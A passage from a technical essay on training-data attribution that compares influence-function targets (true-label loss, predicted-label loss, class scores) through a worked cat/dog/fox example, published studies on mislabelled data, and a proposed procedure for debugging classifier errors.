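| D, fox taken for a cat | −0.35 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| E, fox taken for a dog | 0.17 | −0.23 | −0.5 |

With "dog" in place of the true label, the earlier formula for $B$ gives D a score of $0.25 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.05$, which matches the table. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also derives this formula.

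### How the lists differ

C has the largest score in magnitude under every target. It is the strongest opponent for the true-label loss and the strongest proponent for the other two targets. Someone looking for bad labels would find it with any of the three targets if they checked the right end of the list.

C's scores are large because its residual is large, meaning that the model's prediction is far from C's label. An image that the model fitted perfectly would have a residual of zero and score zero for every target. Each checkpoint's term in TracIn contains this residual, as Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) note in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*. Koh and Liang left the corresponding factor out of an influence function for a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images that should have had almost no influence then appeared to have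 a lot.

C comes first for both targets, but the order after it differs. From strongest to weakest, the opponents for the true-label loss are C, D and B, and the proponents for the predicted-label loss are C, B and D. The fox therefore did more than the ordinary dog to make "cat" less likely, but the dog did more to make "dog" likely. A and E also change places, because the ordinary cat is the strongest proponent for "cat" and the fox that looks like a dog is the strongest opponent for "dog". Reversing the true-label list to get the predicted-label list would therefore put both pairs in the wrong order.

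D is the least intuitive row, because it is a proponent for the loss on "dog" even though it lowers the dog score. Per unit of learning rate, a step on D changes the photograph's cat score by −0.5, its dog score by −0.1 and its fox score by 0.6. Weighted by the photograph's probabilities, the average change is $-0.15 - 0.06 + 0.06 = -0.15$. The cat score falls by more than this average and the dog score by less, so the probability of the wrong answer, "dog", rises slightly. With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes from 0.600 to 0.603, while the probability of "cat" drops from 0.300 to 0.290.

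E has the opposite effect. It has nothing to do with cats, but it supports the right answer because it lowers the dog score by 0.5 and the cat score by only 0.1.

The predicted-label loss and the dog score happen to put the five images in the same order: C, B, D, A, E. But D has a positive score for one target and a negative score for the other, so it is a proponent for one and an opponent for the other, which the ranking alone doesn't show.

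### Influence across classes

Two foxes have a noticeable effect on how the model classifies a cat, which may seem surprising. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, argue that training examples from different classes hardly affect each other. They analyse the same last-layer product for two examples that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. If the model gives each correct class a probability of $\alpha$ and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, the dot product of the residuals for two different classes is

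$$-\frac{d\,(1-\alpha)^2}{(d-1)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of classes. For two examples of the same class, the product is positive and $d-1$ times as large.

Their assumption fails when the test example is misclassified. The cat photograph's residual for its true label is large in both the cat and dog entries, so any training image that changes either score can affect the true-label loss. Image D, a fox, has a slightly larger effect on that loss than image A, a cat.

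Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues also found that when clean examples from two classes did affect each other, the effect was about equally likely to be positive or negative. They treat the sign as noise, but it can have a cause. D and E are both foxes, and they have opposite signs for the true-label loss because the model classifies one as a cat and the other as a dog.

### What a small score does not mean

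B's label matters as much as C's, even though B's true-label score is only −0.18, less than a fifth the size of C's. Changing C's label from "dog" to "cat" would turn it into another A and raise its true-label score from −0.96 to 0.34, a change of 1.30. Mistakenly changing B's label to "cat" would make its residual $(0.9, -0.8, -0.1)$ and raise its score from −0.18 to 1.12, also a change of 1.30. Switching a label from "dog" to "cat" adds 1 to the cat entry of the residual and subtracts 1 from the dog entry, whatever the model predicts for the image.

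Attribution scores measure the effect of reweighting a training example, which differs from the effect of changing its label. Geertsema and Geertsema compared the two on a classifier trained on 2,000 handwritten digits. They changed training labels, retrained the model, and used $R^2$ to measure how well each method had predicted the shifts in the model's outputs. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average shift every time. Influence functions scored −0.20, and a measure built for label changes scored 0.92.

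### Similar cases in real datasets

Yeh and colleagues studied an animal-photograph classifier that misclassified 15 of 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples. These images showed antelopes but were labeled as other animals, such as zebra or elephant. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the model learned from these images to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears with another large object.

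D closely parallels the antelopes. The model takes it for a cat, but its label is fox, and training on it lowers the cat score. However, the explanation for the antelopes concerns the score of the true class, and D lowers the dog score by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the cat score. Someone who attributed only the score of the predicted class could easily overlook such an image.

An ImageNet example from Garima and colleagues resembles row A. Their model misclassified a microphone as a band-aid, and the top proponents were microphones of a different style. They suggest that adding training images that look more like the test image might fix the error. Before making the lists, they removed the training images that the model misclassified, since such images have large gradients and appear in the lists for many different test images. The same filter would remove C, D and E from the table,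 leaving one cat as a proponent for "cat" and one dog as an opponent. The shorter lists would be easier to read but would no longer include the mislabelled image.

### Checking the estimate with an actual step

The loss scores are first-order estimates, so they treat the loss as linear near the current parameters. We can check their accuracy by taking one gradient step on C with a learning rate of 0.1. The step changes the photograph's class scores by −0.07 for cat, 0.08 for dog and −0.01 for fox, and the softmax gives new probabilities of 0.272, 0.632 and 0.096.

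| Target | Before | After | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-label loss | 1.204 | 1.302 | +0.098 | +0.096 |
| Predicted-label loss | 0.511 | 0.459 | −0.052 | −0.054 |

The dog score rises by exactly 0.08, because it is linear in the last layer's weights. Both losses end up about 0.002 higher than estimated, because they share the term $\log\sum_k e^{s_k}$. This term curves upwards, so a linear estimate is too low by the same amount for either label.

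The estimates' error grows roughly with the square of the step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives a bound on this error that also grows with the square of the training example's residual, so the estimates are least accurate for images with large residuals, like C. With a learning rate of 1, the true-label loss would rise by 1.15 instead of the estimated 0.96.

Weak scores are more fragile because a small error can change their sign. For example, a step on D with a learning rate of 1 is estimated to lower the loss on "dog" by 0.05, but it raises the loss by 0.002. D is a proponent for "dog" only if the steps are small.

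Steps in real training are usually small enough for the estimate to work well. Garima and colleagues compared the estimated and actual changes in loss at every training step for 100 handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978. This is strong evidence that the estimates rise and fall with the real changes, though the correlation could be just as high if the estimates were consistently too small.

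Because the test loss is curved, the scores are also not exactly additive. If a single step used two copies of C at a learning rate of 0.1 each, the true-label loss would rise by 0.201, slightly more than twice 0.098. Heo and colleagues add a second-order term to influence functions to account for such interactions when estimating the effect of a group of examples.

### Unequal similarity

In a real model, the five images would have different feature dot products with the test photograph, so each row of the table would be multiplied by its own factor, the same for all three targets. A positive factor keeps the signs within a row but can change the order of the rows.

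C would no longer be the top true-label opponent if its similarity to the photograph were less than about 0.36 times D's. It would lose first place among the predicted-label proponents to B if its similarity were less than about 0.22 times B's. B and D still exchange places as long as B's dot product is between about 0.42 and 1.94 times D's.

According to *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), a method that ignores similarity and uses residuals alone amounts to a filter that picks proponents from the test example's class and opponents from the other classes that the model ranks highly. The strongest proponent and opponent for "cat" in the table fit that description, since their labels are "cat" and "dog". E does not fit, because it is a fox and still a proponent. It would even outrank a cat that the model had learned well, since a training cat with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 would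 score only 0.034. Similarity would normally separate a relevant fox from an irrelevant one.

If we include the layers below the last one, similarity becomes a matrix with an entry for each pair of classes, as both Heo and colleagues and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* show, because changing shared features to lower one class score can lower another too. Suppose that any push on the photograph's cat score also moves its dog score half as far in the same direction, and vice versa. A step on D would then change the cat, dog and fox scores by −0.55, −0.35 and 0.6 per unit of learning rate. D's predicted-label score would fall from 0.05 to −0.035, making D a weak opponent for "dog". C would still be the strongest opponent for "cat", with a score of −0.47.

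### Curvature of the training loss

Unlike TracIn, influence functions include the inverse Hessian, which can turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

For a simple illustration, take a model with two classes and two features that usually occur together in the training data. Let the Hessian be

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The test image has features $(1, 0.2)$ and a training image has features $(0.2, 1)$. Their plain dot product is 0.4, but with $H^{-1}$ between them it becomes −1.2. Most training images have both features. To fit this unusual one without disturbing its predictions for the others, the model raises the weight on the second feature and lowers the weight on the first, which matters most for the test image.

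Koh and Liang saw this effect in their classifier of 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful. With the Hessian included, many harmful images had the same label as the test image. One training image of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the two were very different by the model's measure.

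An ordinary cat like A could therefore be an opponent for the true-label loss under an influence function, although the table lists it as the strongest proponent. With two classes, if the similarity changes sign, the training image's role reverses for every target. With three classes, the Hessian also mixes the class scores, so multiplying each image's entries by a single number cannot correct the table.

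### Many checkpoints

The table describes one moment in training, and C's scores depend heavily on which moment it is. At the start, a model might give every image a probability of one third for each class. B and C would then have the same residual, since both have the label "dog", and each would score −0.33 for the true-label loss, even though one of the labels is wrong.

Later, C's prediction tends to move towards the class of images that look like it. In an experiment with three classes of artificial data, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* finds that the prediction for a training example with a misleading label first moves towards the class its neighbours suggest. As the model learns the neighbours, their residuals shrink and they stop influencing the prediction. The example's own label then has the stronger effect, and the prediction moves towards it. The table shows C partway through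 this process, when the model still gives "cat" 0.7.

By the end of training, the model may have memorised the wrong label. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a network that reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set, so it must have learned nearly all the wrong labels. If the model by then gave C probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, C's residual would be $(-0.02, 0.03, -0.01)$. If the test photograph's probabilities were unchanged, C's true-label score would be only −0.031, and a search of the last checkpoint alone could easily miss C.

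With equal learning rates, C's TracIn total over these three moments would be about −1.32, and nearly three quarters of it would come from the middle one. Garima and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, scores from one mid-training checkpoint matched the scores from all training steps better than scores from the last checkpoint did. The best checkpoint for finding mislabelled images also varied by class. When they ranked CIFAR-10 images by each image's influence on its own loss, more mislabelled deer and frogs appeared near the top with an early checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks with a later one.

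## Which target helps to find the training data behind an error?

A developer who investigates an error usually wants to know which training examples to delete, which labels to correct and what data to collect. The true-label loss is the natural target, because correcting an error means raising the probability of the right answer. Training examples that pushed the model away from that answer (opponents) are candidates for removal or relabelling, while those that pushed it towards the answer (proponents) suggest what further data might help.

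*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a debugging routine of this kind. When a model assigns a test image of class A to class B, a developer scores every training image and inspects those with the lowest scores. An extra training step on one of these images would raise the loss on the test image. These images are often labeled B. When a classifier called a sheep a dog, the two most harmful training images were a picture of a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and a picture of a dog and a sheep together.

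### Proponents and missing data

Sometimes the training set contains nothing wrong but lacks something the model needed. This may be why the ImageNet model of Garima and colleagues mistook a microphone for a band-aid, the only error among the five test images for which they showed proponents and opponents. They don't say which label they used to compute the scores, but the proponents were mostly images with the test image's own label, which is consistent with the true-label loss. With the predicted-label loss, the proponents would probably have been images of band-aids.

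They suggest adding microphone images in the style of the test image, but they did not add any and retrain. The proponent list is weak evidence that such images are missing. ImageNet has well over a thousand training images per class on average, and a suitable microphone image could rank low because the model already fits it well. Searching the microphone class for similar images would be a more direct check.

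We know that data was missing in the hospital experiment because Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from the training set. This raised the readmission rate among children in the training set from 12.5% to 75%. They first looked for the fault in the model's coefficients, but 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. The attribution scores did single out the four remaining children. Koh and Liang then estimated how changing each feature of a training patient would affect the test loss, and this pointed to the feature for being a child.

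The three readmitted children were strong opponents, but their records were correct. Deleting them would leave only one child, who was not readmitted, so the readmission rate among children would be zero. A better repair would be to restore the 20 missing children, who were not readmitted either and so resemble the one child who was a proponent. Koh and Liang did not report retraining the model after either change. Their experiment also can't be used to choose between the two losses, because with two outcomes the predicted-label list is the true-label list in reverse order.

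### Opponents of two kinds

With more than two classes, the true-label opponents include both training examples that raised the wrong class's score and examples that lowered the right class's score. For example, the model gave the cat photograph 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The mislabelled cat (C) and the ordinary dog (B) both raised the photograph's dog score, while the fox that the model took for a cat (D) mainly lowered its cat score. All three are opponents for the loss on "cat", but they call for different responses. C needs a new label, and B needs no change. D is also correctly labelled, but more pictures of cats and foxes might help the model tell them apart.

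The predicted-label proponents separate these causes better. C and B rank highest, while D scores close to zero, at 0.05. A developer who suspects that mislabelled pictures led the model to predict "dog" should therefore start with this list. The list is poorly suited to finding suppression, which is how Yeh and colleagues explain why their classifier labelled antelopes as deer.

That explanation rests on four training images of antelopes that were labeled as other animals. They were among the top inhibitory examples for all 12 of these errors, or "almost all" according to a figure caption. The images inhibit the antelope score, so the target is the score of the true class, a fourth target besides the two losses and the score of the predicted class. It can help to explain why the antelope score was low, but not why deer came first instead of some other animal.

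Yeh and colleagues mention that the classifier also mistakes one of the four training images for a deer. Training on such an image would lower the deer score more than the antelope score. Suppose the model gives the image probabilities of 0.3 for antelope, 0.5 for deer and 0.2 for elephant, and its label is "elephant". Per unit of learning rate, a training step on it changes the three scores of an equally similar test antelope by −0.3, −0.5 and 0.8. The image is inhibitory for "antelope", but it reduces deer's lead over antelope. If the test antelope's own probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the image scores +0.01 for the true-label loss, which makes it a very weak proponent. Deleting it could make the confusion with deer slightly worse.

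There are other reasons for caution. Yeh and colleagues computed these representer values by fitting a regularised copy of the last layer to the original network's outputs, so the training labels affect the list only through what the network had already learned. The analysis also focuses on errors. If the same four images inhibit the antelope score for the 166 antelopes that the classifier got right, they cannot by themselves explain why it failed on the others. The classifier also misclassified eight of the 863 training antelopes, six of them as deer. This confirms that it tends to confuse the two animals, but it doesn't show that the four images are the cause. Yeh and colleagues propose removing such images or allowing several labels per image, but report no retraining to test either idea.

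### What has to change for the prediction to change

For the model to get the cat photograph right, "cat" must overtake "dog". That depends on the gap between the two class scores, which is now $\log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$. An example's attribution score for this gap is its predicted-label score minus its true-label score. For the five training images the gap scores are:

| Training image | Score for dog's lead over cat |
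|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | −0.5 |
| B, ordinary dog | 0.3 |
| C, cat mislabelled "dog" | 1.5 |
| D, fox taken for a cat | 0.4 |
| E, fox taken for a dog | −0.4 |

Undoing a training step on D would therefore do more to correct the error than undoing one on B, even though B is the stronger proponent for the loss on "dog".

The true-label list can mislead too. The model might give another fox probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.2 for fox. This fox scores −0.12 for both losses, so it is an opponent for "cat", but its gap score is zero. Removing it would raise the probabilities of cat and dog in the same proportion, so the model would still answer "dog".

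Deleting C changes the gap by 1.5 and deleting B changes it by only 0.3, but relabelling either of them as "cat" changes it by 2.0. Relabelling can therefore flip a prediction with fewer examples than removal, but it works just as well on correctly labelled examples.

### Does changing the data correct the error?

Koh and Liang credit Cadamuro and colleagues with studying in 2016 how to correct a wrong prediction by changing a few training labels, for linear regression and Gaussian processes. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip a prediction. They used binary logistic regression, and their target was the predicted probability, which is convenient because the prediction flips at a threshold, usually 0.5. Their algorithm adds up the estimated effects of removing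 texts, largest first, until the total should be enough to move the probability across that threshold.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, adapted the algorithm to relabelling. Both studies then retrained the model to see whether the prediction really changed. These are the results for classifiers that use word counts, as percentages of the test texts:

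| Dataset | Removal: set found | Removal: prediction flipped | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Essays | 12% | 12% | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 65% | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets | 99% | 98% | 100% | 75% |

When the algorithm found a set of training examples to remove, retraining without them nearly always flipped the prediction. It found a set to relabel more often, but retraining with the new labels was less likely to flip the prediction, perhaps because relabelling an example is a larger change than removing it and the linear estimate is therefore less accurate. The abstract of the relabelling study says that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction, but the study's own results contradict this.

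Relabelling needed far fewer examples than removal. On unaltered data, it took an average of 138.5 movie reviews out of 6,920, compared with 712.8 for removal. A second version of the removal algorithm, which re-estimates the effects after each pass, found smaller sets. In the removal study, this version reduced the average set size for movie reviews from 247 to 151 and still flipped 78% of predictions, but the success rate for tweets fell from 98% to 91%.

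These percentages cover correct predictions as well as errors, so they do not measure how often an error can be repaired. In the removal study, Yang and colleagues describe two errors that they corrected by deleting one training text each. In the first, the model called a positive film review negative because of a negative training review that also mentioned sex and drugs. In the second, the model denied an "A" to an essay about a cyclist because of a lower-graded essay about the mood of a memoir. Neither training text had an obviously wrong label. Yang and colleagues warn that a person must judge whether the selected texts are faulty or irrelevant, and that removing any of several different sets of texts may flip the same prediction.

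An attack by Koh and Liang is stronger evidence for the same point. They took 591 test images that a dog-and-fish classifier got right and made invisible changes to training images. For 57% of the test images, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction, and altering ten was enough for all but one. A flip therefore proves that the chosen training data had influence, but not that anything was wrong with it.

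To test whether the selected examples tend to be faulty, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in their relabelling study and computed relabelling and removal sets for the resulting errors. On loan applications, the average relabelling set contained 11.6 mislabelled examples and 22.9 correct ones. The mislabelled share was therefore 34%, hardly better than the 30% expected from random picking, compared with 63% for the better of the two removal algorithms. On movie reviews the shares were 38% for relabelling and 46% for removal, though the sets contained only two to four reviews. On hate speech they were 87% and 83%. Yang and colleagues recommend relabelling because its smaller sets take less effort to inspect, but the loan result favours removal for finding wrong labels. Judging by the arithmetic for B and C, the reason may be that the effect of deleting an example grows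 with its residual, which tends to be large when the label is wrong, while the effect of relabelling it doesn't depend on the residual.

Relabelling sets can still expose a systematic fault. Yang and colleagues gave each loan applicant an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and changed the labels of 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X to "default". The altered records made up an average of 60% of the relabelling set for misclassified applicants with tag X, compared with 23% for those with tag Y.

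The removal study by Yang and colleagues comes closest to testing one target against another. They removed movie reviews according to several rankings and found that their probability-based score moved predictions more than Koh and Liang's loss-based score. But for two-class logistic regression, the two scores must rank the training reviews in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. The advantage must therefore come from which end of the list they removed or from details of the computation, not from a better ranking.

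None of the studies described here compares the targets on the same errors in a multi-class problem by ranking the training data by each target, changing the top examples and retraining. The choice of target for debugging is therefore based on the algebra and on individual cases.

### Other ways of repairing a model

Full retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead train the existing model for a few more steps. *FastIF* (2020) justifies this by showing that fine-tuning on influential examples approximates retraining with more weight on them, if the step is scaled by the inverse Hessian. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) proposes two ways to correct an error by fine-tuning, both based on the model's wrong prediction. One takes the 50 strongest proponents of that prediction, relabels them with the test example's correct class,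 and fine-tunes on them. The other fine-tunes on the 50 strongest opponents of that prediction, with their labels unchanged.

For the cat photograph, the first correction would relabel the ordinary dog B as a cat, along with the mislabelled C. This might well fix the model's prediction for the photograph, but it would also teach the model that B is a cat. The second correction is safer because it would give extra weight to A and E, whose labels are correct.

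*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) starts from a set of similar failures instead of one error. It looks for the training examples that contributed most to these failures, then adapts the model to correct them while keeping its performance on everything else. The method assumes that harmful training data, such as wrong labels or poor images, caused the failures. Deleting data may fix such problems, but it could not supply the missing data on children in the hospital experiment.

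Planted errors provide a cleaner test because the researchers know which training data is responsible. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes training examples with altered facts, such as one that moves the origin of an Italian cheese to Canada. For each altered entity, *DATE-LM* traced the wrong answer to training examples, removed the ten ranked highest, and retrained the models. The retrained models gave the false answers less often, and attribution methods did better than simpler baselines.

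Many attribution papers include a similar test that starts from correct predictions and tries to make them wrong. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) took 100 correctly classified test examples, removed the strongest proponents of each and retrained to see whether the model would now get it wrong. This is a reasonable test of an attribution method, but it provides little evidence about which target to use for errors, because the true and predicted labels are the same when a prediction is correct.

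### Finding wrong labels without a test error

A developer who mainly wants to clean the training set can use self-influence, which doesn't require a misclassified test example. Self-influence measures how much a training example lowers the loss on its own recorded label. A mislabeled example often has high self-influence because little else in the training data leads the model to predict that label.

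Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the spam labels in a set of 4,147 emails, then checked emails, corrected the wrong labels and retrained the model. Checking emails in order of self-influence gave better results than checking them from highest to lowest training loss or at random. Garima and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, where wrong labels had lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer values. Correcting the mislabelled images found with TracIn also improved accuracy the most.

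In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied self-influence to the MNIST handwritten digits without adding any errors. They judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images to be mislabelled or ambiguous. They also give formulas for adjusting a trained model as if a bad example had been left out or correctly labelled, but leave testing them to future work.

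These experiments are good evidence for using the loss on the recorded label to clean a dataset, although a high score alone does not show that a label is wrong. If the five training images all have features of length 1, their self-influence in the last layer is the sum of their squared residuals. That sum is 1.14 for the mislabelled cat, 0.62 for each fox, 0.14 for the ordinary cat and 0.06 for the ordinary dog. The foxes have the next-highest scores because the model gets them wrong, even though their labels are correct.

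### When the test label is wrong

Now suppose the test label is wrong. The photograph shows a dog, but an annotator recorded "cat", and the model gives it 0.01 for cat, 0.98 for dog and 0.01 for fox. The ordinary dog B then scores −0.29 for the loss on "cat", which makes it a stronger opponent than before. Deleting B to fix this "error" would damage a correct prediction, because B helped the model learn to recognise dogs. If the strongest opponents are clear, correctly labelled pictures that resemble the test image, the developer should suspect the test label first.

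B's score for the loss on "dog" is only 0.006, because the model is already almost certain of that answer. This difference matters when a developer adds up scores over many errors. A good model will often be confident in its prediction for a mislabelled test example, and that prediction is counted as an error. Confident errors carry the most weight in a sum of true-label scores and almost none in a sum of predicted-label scores. A training example that ranks high only in the true-label sum may therefore rank high because of labelling mistakes in the test set.

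Sometimes neither label is wrong. A picture of a sheep and a dog could reasonably be labeled "sheep" or "dog", and no change to the training set will reliably make the model predict whichever one the annotator recorded.

### What developers ask for

To find out what people would want from training-data attribution, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 10 machine-learning practitioners in areas such as health care, human resources and autonomous vehicles. None knew of training-data attribution. People who only used a model generally had little interest in its training data, or no time for it, while those who built models spent much of their time checking and correcting data. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that model developers were the main users and debugging the main use.

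They then surveyed 31 people with experience of developing models. The participants imagined working on an app that identifies birds and on another that scores credit applications. In each task they saw an error and chose which information about the training data would be most useful for understanding it. One of the choices was the quantity to explain:

| Quantity | Bird task | Credit task | Both tasks |
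|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 60.0% | 35.5% | 47.5% |
| Probability of the true class | 30.0% | 22.6% | 26.2% |
| Probability of the predicted class | 10.0% | 41.9% | 26.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues report no significant preference, which is surprising for the bird task. The percentages for that task correspond to 18, 9 and 3 of 30 answers. A chi-squared test of these counts against an even split gives a statistic of 11.4 and a p-value of about 0.003, which would stay below 0.05 after a correction for nine tests.

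For a single model, the loss on the true label and the probability of the true class rank training examples identically, although some participants preferred the loss for the bird task because they thought it contained information about all the classes. If these two targets are counted together, 90% of the answers in the bird task favoured a true-label target, but two of the three options were true-label targets. The credit task has only two outcomes, so choosing the predicted class would just reverse the ranking.

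Participants agreed more about how many training examples they wanted. They could ask for up to ten, and they asked for all ten in 64% of answers and for just one in none. They wanted enough examples to judge whether their own theory of the error was right. Nguyen and colleagues also found that participants wanted to add data in 26 answers, change labels in 14, and remove a group of examples in 11. These counts support looking at proponents as well as opponents.

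In the study, "attributing errors" means tracing a group of similar test errors to a group of training examples, because one error may be part of a wider problem. The phrase does not refer to the choice of target. This idea came up only four times, mainly in additional comments. The sample was small, and the participants worked with a mock-up instead of debugging their own models, so the counts are a rough guide to what developers want and do not show which information would help.

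### A debugging procedure

The following procedure uses both losses and tests the result by retraining.

1. **Check the test label.** Ask someone to label the example without seeing the recorded label or the model's prediction. If the recorded label is wrong, correct it and leave the training data alone.

2. **Compute both lists.** Score the training examples for the true-label loss and for the predicted-label loss, and keep the proponents and opponents of each. Subtract the true-label score from the predicted-label score to see which examples gave the wrong class its lead.

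3. **Compare the lists.** An example that ranks high among both the true-label opponents and the predicted-label proponents moved the model from the right class to the wrong one, so check its label first. If it ranks high only among the true-label opponents, it may have suppressed the right class. Look for pictures with two objects, or for a third class that resembles the right one. The true-label proponents give an idea of what to collect, and a search of the training set can show whether such data is already there.

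4. **Pool similar errors.** Group test examples that share both a true class and a predicted class, such as the 12 antelopes called deer, and look for training examples that recur. Compute the lists from half of the group and keep the other half for testing. Make the same lists for correctly classified examples of the true class, since a training example with a large gradient can recur in almost any list.

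5. **Change the data according to the cause.** Correct labels that are wrong, and add data where the training set has a gap. Remove examples that are corrupt or irrelevant, but do not remove or relabel a sound example just because doing so would flip the prediction.

6. **Retrain several times.** Yu and colleagues point out that randomness in training affects the results of leave-one-out retraining. An error near the decision boundary may disappear in a new run even if the data stays the same. Train several models on the original data and several on the changed data, with different random seeds, and compare how often the error occurs. Measure accuracy on the errors kept for testing and on the rest of the test set as well.

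7. **Compare with random removal.** Remove the same number of randomly chosen examples with the same labels, and retrain again. Matching the labels matters because deleting 50 pictures of deer makes "deer" a less likely answer whichever pictures they are. If random deer work as well as the selected ones, the attribution scores have not located the cause of the error.

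## Which target explains a prediction to the person who receives it?

Someone who uses a model but didn't build it may want to know where an answer came from. If an app labels a cat photograph "dog", the user will ask why it answered "dog". The predicted-label loss and the dog score both concern that answer, while the true-label loss concerns "cat", which the app never displayed.

### The case for the predicted label

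In everyday use, the predicted label is always available, but a new input such as a photograph usually has no recorded true label, since there would be little need for the model if the right answer were already known.

A list based on the true-label loss would also be hard for a user to read, because its proponents are training examples that supported the model's answer when the model is right, but a different answer when it is wrong. Users would have to know whether the model was right before they could interpret the list, and that may be what they are trying to judge. With the predicted label, a proponent is always a training example that made the model more confident in the answer it gave.

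### "Why dog?" and "why dog instead of cat?"

The dog score ignores the outputs for cat and fox, while the predicted-label loss takes these rivals into account. As before, let $a_k$ be a training example's attribution score for class score $s_k$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives class $k$ for the test example. Because the probabilities add up to one, the earlier formula for the predicted-label score can be rearranged as

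$$b_q = \sum_{k\neq q} p_k\,(a_q - a_k)$$

Each bracket is the example's effect on the predicted class's lead over one rival, and the rival's probability is its weight. The predicted-label loss therefore answers "why dog instead of the others?", and the more probable rivals count for more. These are the scores for the five training images from the worked example, where the model gave the photograph 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for fox:

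| Training image | Dog score | Dog's lead over cat | Dog's lead over fox | Predicted-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.16 |
| B, ordinary dog | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| C, cat mislabelled "dog" | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| D, fox taken for a cat | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.05 |
| E, fox taken for a dog | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.23 |

For D, the calculation is $0.3\times 0.4 + 0.1\times(-0.7) = 0.05$. This picture of a fox would puzzle a user who was shown it as a reason for the answer "dog", but it makes some sense as a reason the model did not answer "cat".

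The dog score gives a list that is easier to understand, since in many networks its last-layer proponents all have the label "dog". But it can also give a high rank to an image that had no effect on the answer.

The predicted label's lead over a particular alternative is a better target for users who have that alternative in mind. Nematov and colleagues stress the value of such contrasts, citing the philosopher Peter Lipton's work on contrastive explanation. When there are only two outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan, the lead and the predicted-label loss rank the training examples identically.

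The size of the scores can also mislead users. Predicted-label scores shrink towards zero as the model becomes more certain, so an app that displayed them would make the training data look almost irrelevant to the model's most confident answers.

### Why the same odd examples keep appearing

A list of training examples can be a poor explanation even when it is computed for the right label. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) noticed that influence functions often return outliers and mislabelled examples, and that the same ones appear for many different inputs. They proposed a correction, RelatIF, for explanations aimed at end users.

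Barshan and colleagues' illustrations show the strongest proponents for the predicted label. In one of them, a small network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassifies a red truck as a car, and RelatIF returns red cars of a similar shade and shape. The red cars plausibly explain the mistake, but Barshan and colleagues did not retrain the network without them to see whether it would then classify the truck correctly. The proponents for the true label would probably have been trucks, which could not explain why the network predicted "car".

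Ordinary influence functions keep returning the same examples because the score is a dot product, so it depends on both the size and the direction of the parameter change that a training example causes. A training example with a high loss usually has a large gradient and moves the parameters a long way. Suppose an outlier moves them by 10 units at an angle of 80 degrees to the direction that would help most, and a typical example moves them by 1 unit at an angle of 10 degrees. The outlier scores $10\cos 80° = 1.74$ and the typical example scores $\cos 10° = 0.98$, so the outlier ranks first even though its direction is barely related to the test example.

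RelatIF limits how much a training example may change the model overall, then asks which example changes the test loss most within that limit. It has two versions. One limits the distance that the parameters may move to some small $\delta$. Changing the weight of training example $z$ by $\epsilon$ moves them by $|\epsilon|$ times the length of $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, so $|\epsilon|$ can be at most $\delta$ divided by that length. The estimated change in the test loss is $\epsilon$ times the influence score. Since $\delta$ is the same for every training example, the ranking depends on

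$$\frac{\text{score}(z)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\rVert}$$

This is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the parameter change and the most helpful direction. In the example above, the outlier's score falls to 0.17 and the typical example's stays at 0.98.

The other version limits the average squared change in the loss, using labels drawn from the model's predictions. The same reasoning leads to dividing the influence score by the square root of the training example's self-influence. Barshan and colleagues derive this version with the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian, and find that the two versions return similar-looking images.

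To measure the overlap, Barshan and colleagues listed the top five proponents for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The lists contained only 4,869 distinct training images with influence functions, compared with 26,381 or 26,550 with RelatIF, depending on the version. On average, the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.51 for the training images chosen by influence functions and 0.91 or 0.92 for those chosen by RelatIF, so RelatIF's choices were much more typical. They do not state whether they used the test images' true or predicted labels for this count, but the choice would have affected only the 27% of test images that the network misclassified.

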